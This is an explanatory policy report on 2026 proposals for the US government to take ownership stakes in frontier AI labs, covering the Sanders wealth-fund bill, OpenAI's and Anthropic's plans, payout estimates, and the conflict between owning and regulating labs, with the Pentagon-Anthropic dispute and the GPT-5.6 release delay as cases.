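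Governments can also help companies in ways that a ban on bailouts would not cover. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer discuss a bill, passed by the Senate, to speed up energy and data-centre construction. They call it a "covert bailout", the law professor Cheryl Block's term for help such as looser rules, tax relief and protection from competition. That stretches the term, since faster permits help healthy companies as much as failing ones. Their complaint about the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, is more relevant. They say it signalled this summer that some data-centre debt would not have to meet important requirements, which makes the debt easier to sell on. If more investors hold the debt, a collapse would hurt more voters, and the government would find it harder to refuse a rescue.

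### Whether a public stake makes a rescue likelier

Many free-market critics of state shareholding fear that it would increase pressure for a rescue. Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026), an opinion article, asks whether the government would let a business it partly owned fail. The question was a response to OpenAI's talk of giving Washington a 5% stake.

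A 5% stake gives the government little financial reason to rescue OpenAI. If the company's value fell from $852bn to $50bn and it needed $40bn to survive, the government's stake would be worth $2.5bn. Spending $40bn to protect that stake would make little financial sense, because most of the benefit would go to lenders and the other shareholders. The political reasons are stronger, because officials who had praised the investment would have to explain its collapse. If a public fund held the shares for citizens, millions of voters would also have an interest in the company's survival.

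However, the US government owned no shares in General Motors or AIG before it rescued them. It acted because they were large and closely connected to the rest of the economy, which is also true of the biggest AI companies and their lenders. If a rescue is likely anyway, taxpayers already carry the risk without compensation, and acquiring shares in advance would provide some. The concern that state ownership makes a rescue more likely matters most for companies that are too small to force one but have the government as a shareholder. Several of the miners and quantum-computing firms in the federal portfolio fit that description better than OpenAI does.

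## Proposals for a public stake in the AI labs

Taxpayers may already bear some of the risk of an AI crash, and several people have proposed giving them part of the gains as well. By December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders had each backed some form of shared ownership, but the US government still held no shares in a frontier lab.

| Plan | Who would give shares | How many | Who would vote them | What people would get | Stage in December 2026 |
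|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public wealth fund, April 2026 | Left open | Left open | Left open | Returns paid directly to citizens | Discussion paper |
| Sanders's bill, June 2026 | Companies with over $200m of AI sales, by law | 50% | A seven-member commission | 5% of the fund's value a year, if Congress approves it | Introduced, no vote |
| Anthropic's capital accounts, June 2026 | AI companies, by a method still to be chosen | Left open | Left open | Savings accounts that people own themselves | Policy proposal |
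| The 5% talks, July 2026 | OpenAI and other leading labs, as a gift | 5% each | Undecided | Payments from a fund like Alaska's | Early talks, no terms |
| Trump's "partnership", June to October 2026 | Leading labs | Not stated | Not stated | An unspecified share of AI's success | Remarks to journalists |

### OpenAI's wealth fund

Sam Altman suggested government stakes in AI companies to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to an unnamed person cited by Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary in *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies*. OpenAI published a version of this idea in April 2026, in a policy paper about preparing for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the main passage, quoted by Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would buy a wide range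 of long-term assets, including shares in companies that build or use AI. The fund could pay the returns to every citizen, including people who own no shares today.

OpenAI left it to policymakers and AI companies to work out where the fund's money would come from. In a 2021 essay, Altman had proposed taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. A fund that kept all those shares would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after 28. A single gift of 5% equals two years of that tax.

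OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". A critic at Tech Policy Press called the paper a "policymercial", meaning marketing presented as policy. But some of its proposals would cost OpenAI and its investors money. According to The Decoder, these include higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, so the paper presents the fund as an addition to taxes.

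### Five per cent of each lab

Under a plan reported in July, OpenAI and other leading labs would each give the US government a 5% stake, but few details have emerged. It is unclear whether officials would want a veto like the one they have at U.S. Steel (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). OpenAI would donate the shares, according to The Free Press Journal, so taxpayers would pay nothing. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* cites a person familiar with the talks who described them as very preliminary.

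OpenAI has a practical reason to want the other labs to join. If it alone gave shares, its investors would bear a cost that Anthropic's would not. A uniform 5% stake would be hard to apply to Google and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising. They would give away part of a much larger business, most of which predates the AI boom.

Trump liked the idea. In early June he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become the companies' partner, and that he had already spoken to the firms. The remark surprised some of the leading firms, according to four people cited in Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026). People in the industry had been discussing stakes of 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

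Trump was no more specific in a TIME interview published on 1 October. He said he would not nationalise the labs, but when asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Stan (2026) reports the interview in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* and notes that both Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a government stake in the company.

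In November OpenAI sold new shares at a valuation of $1.25tn, below the $1.4tn it had first sought. The buyers were private investors, including a group from the UAE, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Abu Dhabi was therefore able to add to its holding in OpenAI while the US government was still discussing acquiring one.

### What the payouts would come to

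The table shows how much each of about 342m Americans would receive a year if funds of different sizes paid out 5% annually, the rate in Sanders's bill, in equal shares.

| What the fund holds | Value | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at its March valuation of $852bn | $42.6bn | $2.1bn | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI at its November valuation | $62.5bn | $3.1bn | $9 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $128bn | $6.4bn | $19 |
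| 50% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.3tn | $64bn | $186 |
| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's plan | $700bn | $35bn | $102 |
| 50% of all the companies in Sanders's plan | $7tn | $350bn | $1,023 |

Anthropic's value here is the $1.3tn at which its shares closed on their first day of trading.

A gift from OpenAI alone would pay each American the price of a sandwich once a year. For that payment to reach $1,000, OpenAI would have to be worth about $137tn, which is more than annual world output.

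The Alaska Permanent Fund, which the state built up from oil revenue, has more than $89bn and paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025, according to a summary of Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It can pay that much because Alaska has few residents. The fund holds about $120,000 for each of them, while a 5% stake in OpenAI comes to about $180 for each American.

Sanders's plan needs a fund of about $6.8tn to pay everyone $1,000. The fund would own half of each company, so the companies would have to be worth about $13.7tn in total. OpenAI and Anthropic are together worth about $2.6tn, and half of that is less than a fifth of the $7tn Sanders expects. Most of the fund would therefore be shares in chipmakers such as Nvidia and in the AI businesses of the big technology companies.

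### The Sanders bill

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, is the only one of these plans with a full legal text. It covers companies that make more than $200m a year from AI data centres, the chips and other equipment inside them, advanced robots, or AI models trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. Frontier labs passed the training threshold in about 2023.

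The tax works as follows:

1. A company with a mixture of businesses must separate its AI business from the rest within 90 days.
2. The AI business issues new shares to the Treasury until the government owns half. A company with 1bn shares would issue another 1bn, and existing owners would fall from 100% to 50%.
3. Whenever the company issues more shares later, including shares for employees, it must issue the same number to the government.

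The later issues could matter as much to a lab as the first. Suppose a lab is worth $1tn after paying the tax, with the fund and the private owners each holding $500bn. It then sells $50bn of new shares and is worth $1,050bn. The new investors own $50bn and the fund, which must still have half, owns $525bn. That leaves $475bn for the earlier private owners, who have lost $25bn to the fund. They would lose 50 cents for every dollar the lab raised by selling shares. Labs would probably borrow more instead, which would worry the central banks that already think AI companies have too much debt.

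A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares. The president would choose its members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. They would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. They could not own shares in AI companies or work for them for five years after leaving.

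The commission would also put as many directors as it could on each company's board. These directors would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so at the expense of profit. Sanders said this would give the public "the ability to stand up and say no", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Exactly half the votes is enough to block a proposal but not to pass one.

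The bill requires companies to give the government the same proportion of every class of shares. Read literally, the bill would entitle it to a duplicate of the Anthropic founders' controlling share and as many Class T shares as the Long-Term Benefit Trust has. The Trust could then no longer choose directors without the government's agreement. The separation rule also bars companies with other businesses from holding an AI company, which might force Amazon and Alphabet to sell their Anthropic shares.

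The bill bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate how competing companies behave, which fits poorly with the commission's purpose. If the commission thought a new kind of model was dangerous, it would probably want every lab to delay release, since a lab that waited alone would lose customers to the others. But a joint delay would look a lot like the coordination the bill forbids.

### Where the cash would come from

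Sanders's bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's average value each year on payments to citizens or on services such as health care and education. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, the cash that companies pay their shareholders. Half of any dividend would go to private owners, so to give the fund $350bn, the companies would have to pay out $700bn a year, more than all the companies in the S&P 500 paid in 2024.

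Sanders has acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9bn, excluding $2.6bn of pay in shares, on revenue of $10bn in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. The big cloud companies make money but are spending nearly all of it on data centres. If the companies paid dividends of 1% of their value, which is closer to what large American companies pay now, a $7tn fund would collect $70bn, or about $205 per person.

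The commission could press for higher dividends, which would leave the companies less to spend on building. Sanders might accept this, because he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. But the $1,000 depends on the companies keeping their present value, which reflects investors' expectations of fast growth.

Alaska's experience is a reason to be cautious about any promised sum. Its dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, although the fund did not shrink nearly as much. Alaska's legislators decide each year how to divide the money between dividends and public services, and Congress would do the same under the Sanders bill.

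### Anthropic and Amodei

Sanders's bill overstates Anthropic's position by naming the company as a supporter of a sovereign wealth fund for AI. The bill quotes Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a survey of ideas from outside economists and researchers, which the company said did not necessarily represent its own policies. The survey lists sovereign wealth funds among the ideas for a future with dramatic job losses.

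Anthropic set out its own proposals in June 2026 and matched them to the level of unemployment. Anthropic (2026) suggests that, even at today's rate of about 5%, the government should extend the new federal savings accounts for children to all working-age adults and allow them to hold shares in AI companies. People could draw on the money for retraining or moving to a new job. The accounts need to start early because they take years to grow, and Anthropic concedes that they would not help anyone who loses a job soon. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reserves sovereign wealth funds and basic income for a time of unprecedented unemployment, and the company says it is less certain what would work then.

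Anthropic's plan differs from OpenAI's mainly in who would own the shares. The government would probably hold them in a national fund, whereas under Anthropic's plan they would belong to individuals, and no official would need to vote them. The two plans could cost the labs the same amount, and Anthropic has not said how many of its own shares it would contribute. It has promised to help pay for the policies it recommends and has so far committed $350m to research and fellowships, about 0.5% of the value of a 5% stake in the company.

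Amodei leans towards taxes. In a June essay he wrote that fast growth "should create the tax base for shared prosperity". If AI permanently reduced demand for workers, he thought the government could fund a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, according to Fortune (2026). He also mentioned capital accounts, so he has not ruled out shared ownership.

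### Ownership or tax

The economic case for a public stake rests on how unequally shares are owned now. Patterson and Mallaby note in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, that the richest 1% of Americans have nearly a third of the country's wealth and the poorer half only about 2.5%. If machines do more of the work, more of the income will go to their owners, and most people will earn less from their jobs without gaining as owners.

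Shares in AI companies would also work as a kind of insurance. They would probably be worth most if AI replaced a great many workers, which is when people would most need the money. If AI disappointed, the shares would fall, but more people would still have their jobs. This is a good argument for holding AI shares in particular, and OpenAI's plan for a broad mix of assets would provide less of this insurance. The insurance would fail if AI companies crashed and caused a recession, because people would lose their jobs and their payouts together.

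The simplest reply is that the government already takes part of every profitable company's earnings through tax. A lab with a profit of $100bn would pay $21bn at the 21% corporate rate and keep $79bn. A government with 5% of the shares would have a claim on another $3.95bn. Raising the lab's tax rate to about 25% would bring in the same amount without shares, votes or a new fund. By the same calculation, the 50% stake Sanders proposes is equivalent to a tax rate of about 60%.

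A profits tax and a public shareholding differ more while a lab is losing money. The tax raises nothing from OpenAI today, whereas shares have value immediately. It may raise nothing for years, because companies can set past losses against later profits. Supporters of public ownership can also argue that a fund would be harder to reverse than a tax, since Congress can cut a tax rate in any budget but would find it awkward to take away shares that millions of people regard as theirs.

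But taxes could capture gains that shares in the labs would miss. Shares in American labs would give the public nothing from a Chinese model that American businesses use, whereas a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that models process, could apply to it. Competition might also push AI prices down so far that most of the gains went to the companies that use AI. A tax on all profits or OpenAI's broad fund would capture those gains, but a fund of lab shares would not. A fixed gift of 5% of a lab's shares would also shrink as the lab issued new ones. OpenAI sold 14.3% of the company in its March funding round alone, which would have cut a 5% stake to 4.3%.

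Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that if AI companies fell in value, the companies would bear the losses and the government would not. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund's value would fall with the companies', and so would the payments that people had come to expect. If the fund fell 56%, as the government's Intel stake did in five months, a $1,000 payment would become $440.

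Much of the $7tn would come from rich shareholders, since the top 10% of Americans own 93% of shares, according to Gardels. Pension funds and foreign states would also pay. For example, the tax would roughly halve the value of MGX's stake in Anthropic. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation would also lose half its holding.

Critics quoted by The Center Square think the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. A company could not easily escape the bill by moving, because it would still count as American if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States. The damage to investment is a more serious objection. The owners of a new company would lose half of what they had built once its sales passed $200m, and they could avoid that by keeping it small or starting it in another country.

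### What a gift might buy

Some investors doubt that OpenAI's offer is mainly about sharing wealth. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked more like a "political move" to win the administration's favour. When the talks became public, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models. A government with a stake in OpenAI would itself gain from letting the company sell those models.

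Mallaby suspects that the offer was a message to investors before a stock-market listing. He thinks they would take a government stake as a sign that Washington would steer contracts to OpenAI and help keep it afloat. He gives Intel as an example, citing a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook to ask them to consider Intel when they needed chips.

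At a valuation of $1.25tn, giving the government 5% of OpenAI would cost the other shareholders $62.5bn. They would recover that loss if government backing made investors value the company just 5.3% more highly. This could happen without a secret promise, as long as investors believed that the government would protect its stake. Any such gain would come partly at the expense of competitors that had not given a stake, which may be another reason for them to do so.

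Offering a 5% stake voluntarily might also help OpenAI avoid a compulsory 50% one. The commentary *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* calls the offer a bad bargain because the fund would either depend on hype or be far too small to make up for the damage AI does. The payout calculations support the objection about size, since even a 5% stake in every company in Sanders's plan would pay each person about $100 a year.

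These suspicions don't prove that Altman is insincere. He proposed a much larger public claim on companies in 2021, before OpenAI had released ChatGPT or needed much from the White House. But the 2021 plan was a tax that no official could waive in return for a favour, and a negotiated gift offers less protection against such deals.

### What Congress would have to pass

The labs have received no CHIPS Act grants that officials could turn into shares, as they did at Intel. A deal with the labs would therefore probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios. Congress has little legislation ready for this. Patterson and Mallaby mentioned a House bill to renew the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies. As of July, the bill included a framework for government shareholdings. The framework might let an agency hold lab shares, but it would not create a fund for citizens.

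Even if the labs gave their shares away, Congress would have to decide who could hold and vote them, and whether the fund could sell them. It would also have to approve the payments, because the Constitution forbids spending from the Treasury without an appropriation. Putting the shares into the children's savings accounts would avoid the need for a new fund but would still require a change in the law, because those accounts can hold only index funds.

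Sanders's bill faces more obstacles. It would impose a tax, and the Constitution requires tax bills to start in the House. The companies would almost certainly sue. The bill classifies the charge as an excise, a tax on an activity, probably because Congress must divide a direct tax on property among the states by population. But a court might decide that taking half of a company's shares is effectively a tax on property. The bill's ban on bailouts covers only the fund's own money, so it would not stop the Treasury or the Federal Reserve from rescuing a lab.

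Sanders's bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and he would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, and the Senate can pass some tax measures by a simple majority. But Trump, who has ruled out nationalising the labs, would almost certainly veto a 50% tax on them. Overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, more than Democrats won in November. A 5% gift has better prospects, because Trump already likes the idea and OpenAI has offered it.

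## When one government is owner, customer and regulator

Any public stake in the labs would make the US government part-owner of companies whose products it also buys and sometimes restricts. These roles can conflict, because a regulator sometimes has to make decisions that lower a company's value.

### The price of a delay

Suppose the US government owns 5% of OpenAI, a stake worth $62.5bn at the company's November 2026 valuation. Government testers find that a new model can help users break into computer systems, and they propose holding it back for six months. Scenarica's *The Shareholder's Brake* assumes, in a similar case, that the delay takes 10% off the lab's value. A fall of that size would cut OpenAI's value by $125bn and the government's stake by $6.25bn.

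Ten per cent is a plausible guess. On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In November it sold shares at a valuation about a tenth below what it had first sought. Chip shares had fallen sharply in between, so nobody can say how much the halt contributed to the lower valuation.

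Nat Purser, an AI policy adviser at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, fears that a government that owns shares in an AI company would be less willing to enforce safety rules. Scenarica adds that this could happen without corruption. A fund manager whose job is to earn returns ought to point out what a delay would cost, but nobody representing the people an unsafe model might harm has such a precise figure.

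But taxing profits gives the government a similar interest in the labs. If OpenAI's valuation reflects its expected profits after the 21% corporate tax, the Treasury's future share of those profits is worth roughly $330bn, more than five times the 5% stake. A 10% fall in the valuation would cost the Treasury $33bn in future tax and only $6.25bn on the shares. Scenarica prefers taxing the labs because it thinks a government that only taxes them can still say no to them. On these numbers, the tax gives the government more reason to favour the labs than the shares do, but hardly anyone notices lost future tax, whereas a share price falls immediately and any reporter can work out the government's loss.

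Payments to citizens would add to the pressure only if they were large. A fund holding just 5% of OpenAI would pay each American about $9 a year, and the delay would cut that by 90 cents. Under Senator Sanders's plan for a $7tn fund, OpenAI would make up about 9% of the total, so the same delay would cut a $1,000 payment by about $9. An industry-wide pause that lowered every company's value by 10% would cut it by $100. Several lab leaders called in September for development to slow down, and a large public fund would make a slowdown the most unpopular safety measure.

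The politics of owning a stake could make a government either less or more willing to delay a release. On 29 September President Trump promised, "I will never stifle the growth of a technology" that he expects to matter more than the industrial revolution. A president who boasts about the profit on a stake will not want to order a delay that shrinks it. But a part-owner shares the blame for a disaster, and a government with votes or a board seat would struggle to claim it had not known of the danger. The pressure to allow a release is probably stronger, because a delay lowers the share price at once and the disaster may never happen.

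General Motors is a rough test of whether a government regulates a company less strictly when it owns it. The Treasury owned about 61% of GM after its 2009 rescue. Some GM cars had ignition switches that could cut the engine and disable the airbags, and in 2010 federal safety regulators declined to open a formal investigation. GM recalled the cars in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares, and later accepted compensation claims for 124 deaths. Government ownership may not explain the regulators' decision, despite the timing, because they had made the same decision in 2007, when the government owned no part of GM. The Transportation Department's inspector general blamed poor data analysis and training.

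### Whether shares give the public a veto

Supporters of public ownership expect the opposite effect. They say shares would let the public block a dangerous product, which regulators often cannot do. Regulators do lack this power, because no federal law requires a lab to get approval before it releases a model. Whether shares would provide it depends on the kind of share.

| Holding | Could the state stop a release? | Would a delay cost the state money? |
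|---|---|---|
| 5% without votes | No | Yes |
| 5% with votes | No | Yes |
| 50% with votes and directors | Perhaps, through the board | Yes, ten times as much |
| Golden share | Yes, if its terms cover releases | Hardly any |

Shareholders do not normally vote on products, and a 5% holder could not replace the directors of OpenAI or Anthropic. The government has even less say at Intel, because it agreed to vote with the board on nearly everything.

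A golden share fits the supporters' argument best, since it gives the state a veto with almost no investment to protect. But Congress could create the same veto by law, which would also cover labs that had refused to issue a golden share and could require officials to give reasons that a court can review. Whichever administration was in office would control the golden share, and it might never use the veto to delay a model, or might use it for something else, such as making a lab drop its limits on military use.

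### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon has tried to make Anthropic drop such limits without owning any shares in the company. In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200m over two years. That autumn the Pentagon asked it to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

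Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum on 24 February 2026, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it did not agree to his terms within three days, he would label it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, its contractors or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

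The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. She also found that one of the laws, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, did not cover Anthropic's conduct.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had done this by training Claude to decline certain tasks, even if its motives were good. The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the law she had considered, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But they disagreed with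 her about why the Pentagon acted, finding that the reason was the contract dispute and not Anthropic's public statements.

The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that the government could now designate as a risk any contractor that enforced restrictions the government disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith. According to National Law Review, the ruling is broader still, because a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying might also count as a risk.

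The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors using it in Pentagon work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

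The Pentagon has a reasonable argument for changing supplier. Thayer (2026) objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but that freedom doesn't justify punishing a supplier that says no. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that no company could keep its safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked led to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

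If the government had owned 5% of Anthropic that February, the stake would have been worth $19bn at the company's latest valuation, 95 times the largest possible value of the contract. That would have given the government a good reason not to attack the company, so the stake might have protected Anthropic's limits. It would have given officials little extra power to remove them. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but its valuation rose two and a half times between February and May.

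### Holding back GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the White House cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to release its new model, GPT-5.6, to only a small group at first. This was the first time the US government had tried to limit a frontier model before its public release, according to *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6* (Raj, 2026).

OpenAI agreed. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company shared its partners' names with the government and did not want such a process to become the long-term default. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that there were about 20 partners and that the government had approved them. Sam Altman's public comment also suggests that officials had a say in choosing them. He supported safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out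 of GPT‑5.6*.

The request had no legal force. An executive order that Trump signed that month invites labs to give the government up to 30 days' early access to their most powerful models, but they can decline. The government went further with Anthropic and ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, officials believed that users could get around the safeguards on one of them, Fable 5. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted the officials.

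Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, so the alarm it apparently raised could have reduced the value of its own investment. It also sells Claude to its cloud customers and had a reputation to protect. The episode is modest evidence that an owner will sometimes put safety first, at least when it has another reason to.

The 5% stake that OpenAI reportedly offered a week later would not have helped officials delay the model, since a request was enough.

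### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety. Under the agreement, each company training frontier models should monitor them for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that monitoring, and bring in an independent auditor. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports. The agreement creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

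In its critical commentary *Incumbent Advantage*, AI Central notes that the accord is 308 words long and names no auditors, deadlines or penalties, and that the labs had spent September asking for binding rules. It suspects the labs hope Congress will eventually copy the accord into law, because they already have the staff to comply and smaller rivals don't.

A stake could be useful if it came with a board seat, since a government director on the committee would see the auditors' reports. But a director who represents a large customer is not very independent. A law requiring every lab to send those reports to a regulator would give officials the same information without the government owning shares. Regulators can also demand information during an investigation. AI Central reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, plans to compel documents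 and testimony from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents involving their AI agents.

### Soft nationalisation

In "soft nationalisation", the government gradually gains control of private labs through rules, contracts, security requirements and conditions on releases, rather than by taking ownership as in an ordinary nationalisation. People who expect this in the United States argue that seizing the labs would be expensive, tie the government up in court and drive away the researchers who make them valuable.

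The Cairo Review expects the process to happen in stages. The government first learns more about the labs' work through reports and tests, then sets conditions on who may use their models. Later it brings the labs into classified work and directs some of their capacity. Events in 2026 did not follow that order. In June the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, while the Pentagon was removing other Anthropic models from its systems.

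Calling AI companies nationalised can stretch the term too far, since drug companies also need approval for each new product and sell a great deal to governments, and they are not usually called nationalised. But a drug company knows what evidence the regulator wants, whereas officials decided on GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 case by case. The Cairo Review expects such disputes to lead to new government powers, and warns that foreign customers may turn to freely downloadable Chinese models if Washington can restrict American ones without notice.

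Soft nationalisation also makes share ownership look less important. The US government owns no part of OpenAI, yet it delayed the company's main product.

### China's small stakes

Chinese state bodies sometimes buy shares mainly for the rights attached to them. In 2021 a company set up by state bodies, including one linked to the internet regulator, bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, one of China's leading AI developers. The purchase came with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. A state-linked fund bought a similar 1% stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. Such stakes are worth little as investments, but they give the state a representative inside the company. The 5% of OpenAI that Washington has discussed would be worth far more, and nobody has said whether it would carry any rights.

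China also invests in AI for growth. In early 2025 it launched a national AI fund of 60bn yuan (about $8bn), enough for roughly a sixth of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity at Nvidia's price. City governments, including Hangzhou's, have invested in Zhipu, which develops the GLM models.

The Cairo Review calls the Chinese approach "state steering". Beijing already registers models before release, controls data, allocates computing power and buys AI services, so it has little need to seize a lab. But too much steering could harm the labs, which need talented engineers and the freedom to experiment.

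State shareholdings have not always made Chinese regulators lenient. In November 2020 they stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. The listing would have raised at least $34bn, and China's national social security fund was among the shareholders. But China's leaders direct both the funds and the regulators, and they do not answer to voters if the funds pay out less. An American government would find such a loss harder to ignore.

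### Safeguards

Non-voting shares would stop officials from using a stake to direct a lab. Most of the bank shares the Treasury bought in the 2008 rescues carried few votes, partly for this reason. But non-voting shares lose as much value as voting shares when a regulator delays a model, so they don't reduce the regulator's conflict of interest.

Independent trustees could take decisions about voting and selling shares away from the White House. Sanders's bill tries to do this by limiting the dismissal of its commissioners, but those limits might not last, because in 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Trump to remove members of several independent agencies while they challenged their dismissals. But if the trustees' only duty is to earn returns, independence from the president will make them more determined to oppose delays. Congress could forbid them to lobby safety regulators and require them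 to publish any contact.

A government with equal stakes in every lab would not be tempted to delay one company to benefit another. It would also lose less from delaying a single model. If a delay cost OpenAI $125bn and half of that moved to its competitors, a fund with 5% of each lab would lose about $3.1bn, compared with $6.25bn if it held only 5% of OpenAI. Equal stakes would not reduce the fund's loss from an industry-wide pause. The fund would also have reason to protect existing labs from newcomers, which is why Scenarica compares the 5% gift to a membership fee that only large companies can afford.

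The US government's current structure would make it difficult to separate the owner from the regulator. The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares, controls chip exports and runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. If it also held shares in the labs, the Commerce Secretary would oversee both the testing and the investment. Giving the shares to another department would help, but the GPT-5.6 request came from the White House, which every department answers to. Altman has proposed a US-led international forum to set AI standards, and Axios suggests that this could let the government invest while playing a smaller part in regulation. Other countries might not trust a forum led by a government that owned part of the labs.

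A fixed date for selling the shares would limit how long the conflict lasts. But it would make the conflict worse just before the sale, when a delay would cost the Treasury cash. Selling a little each month over several years would avoid this. A permanent fund for citizens cannot sell everything and close, but it can exchange its lab shares for a broad mix of investments, which would bring it closer to the fund that OpenAI first proposed. If the labs made up 2% of such a fund, a 10% fall in all of them would cut its value by only 0.2%.

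Rules on how the government can delay a model's release would probably protect safety decisions better than rules on the shares it holds. Congress could require the government's testers to publish their criteria, decide within a set time and give reasons that a court can review. This would make it harder for officials to approve a dangerous model to protect the state's investment, or to block a safe one because they had fallen out with the company that made it.
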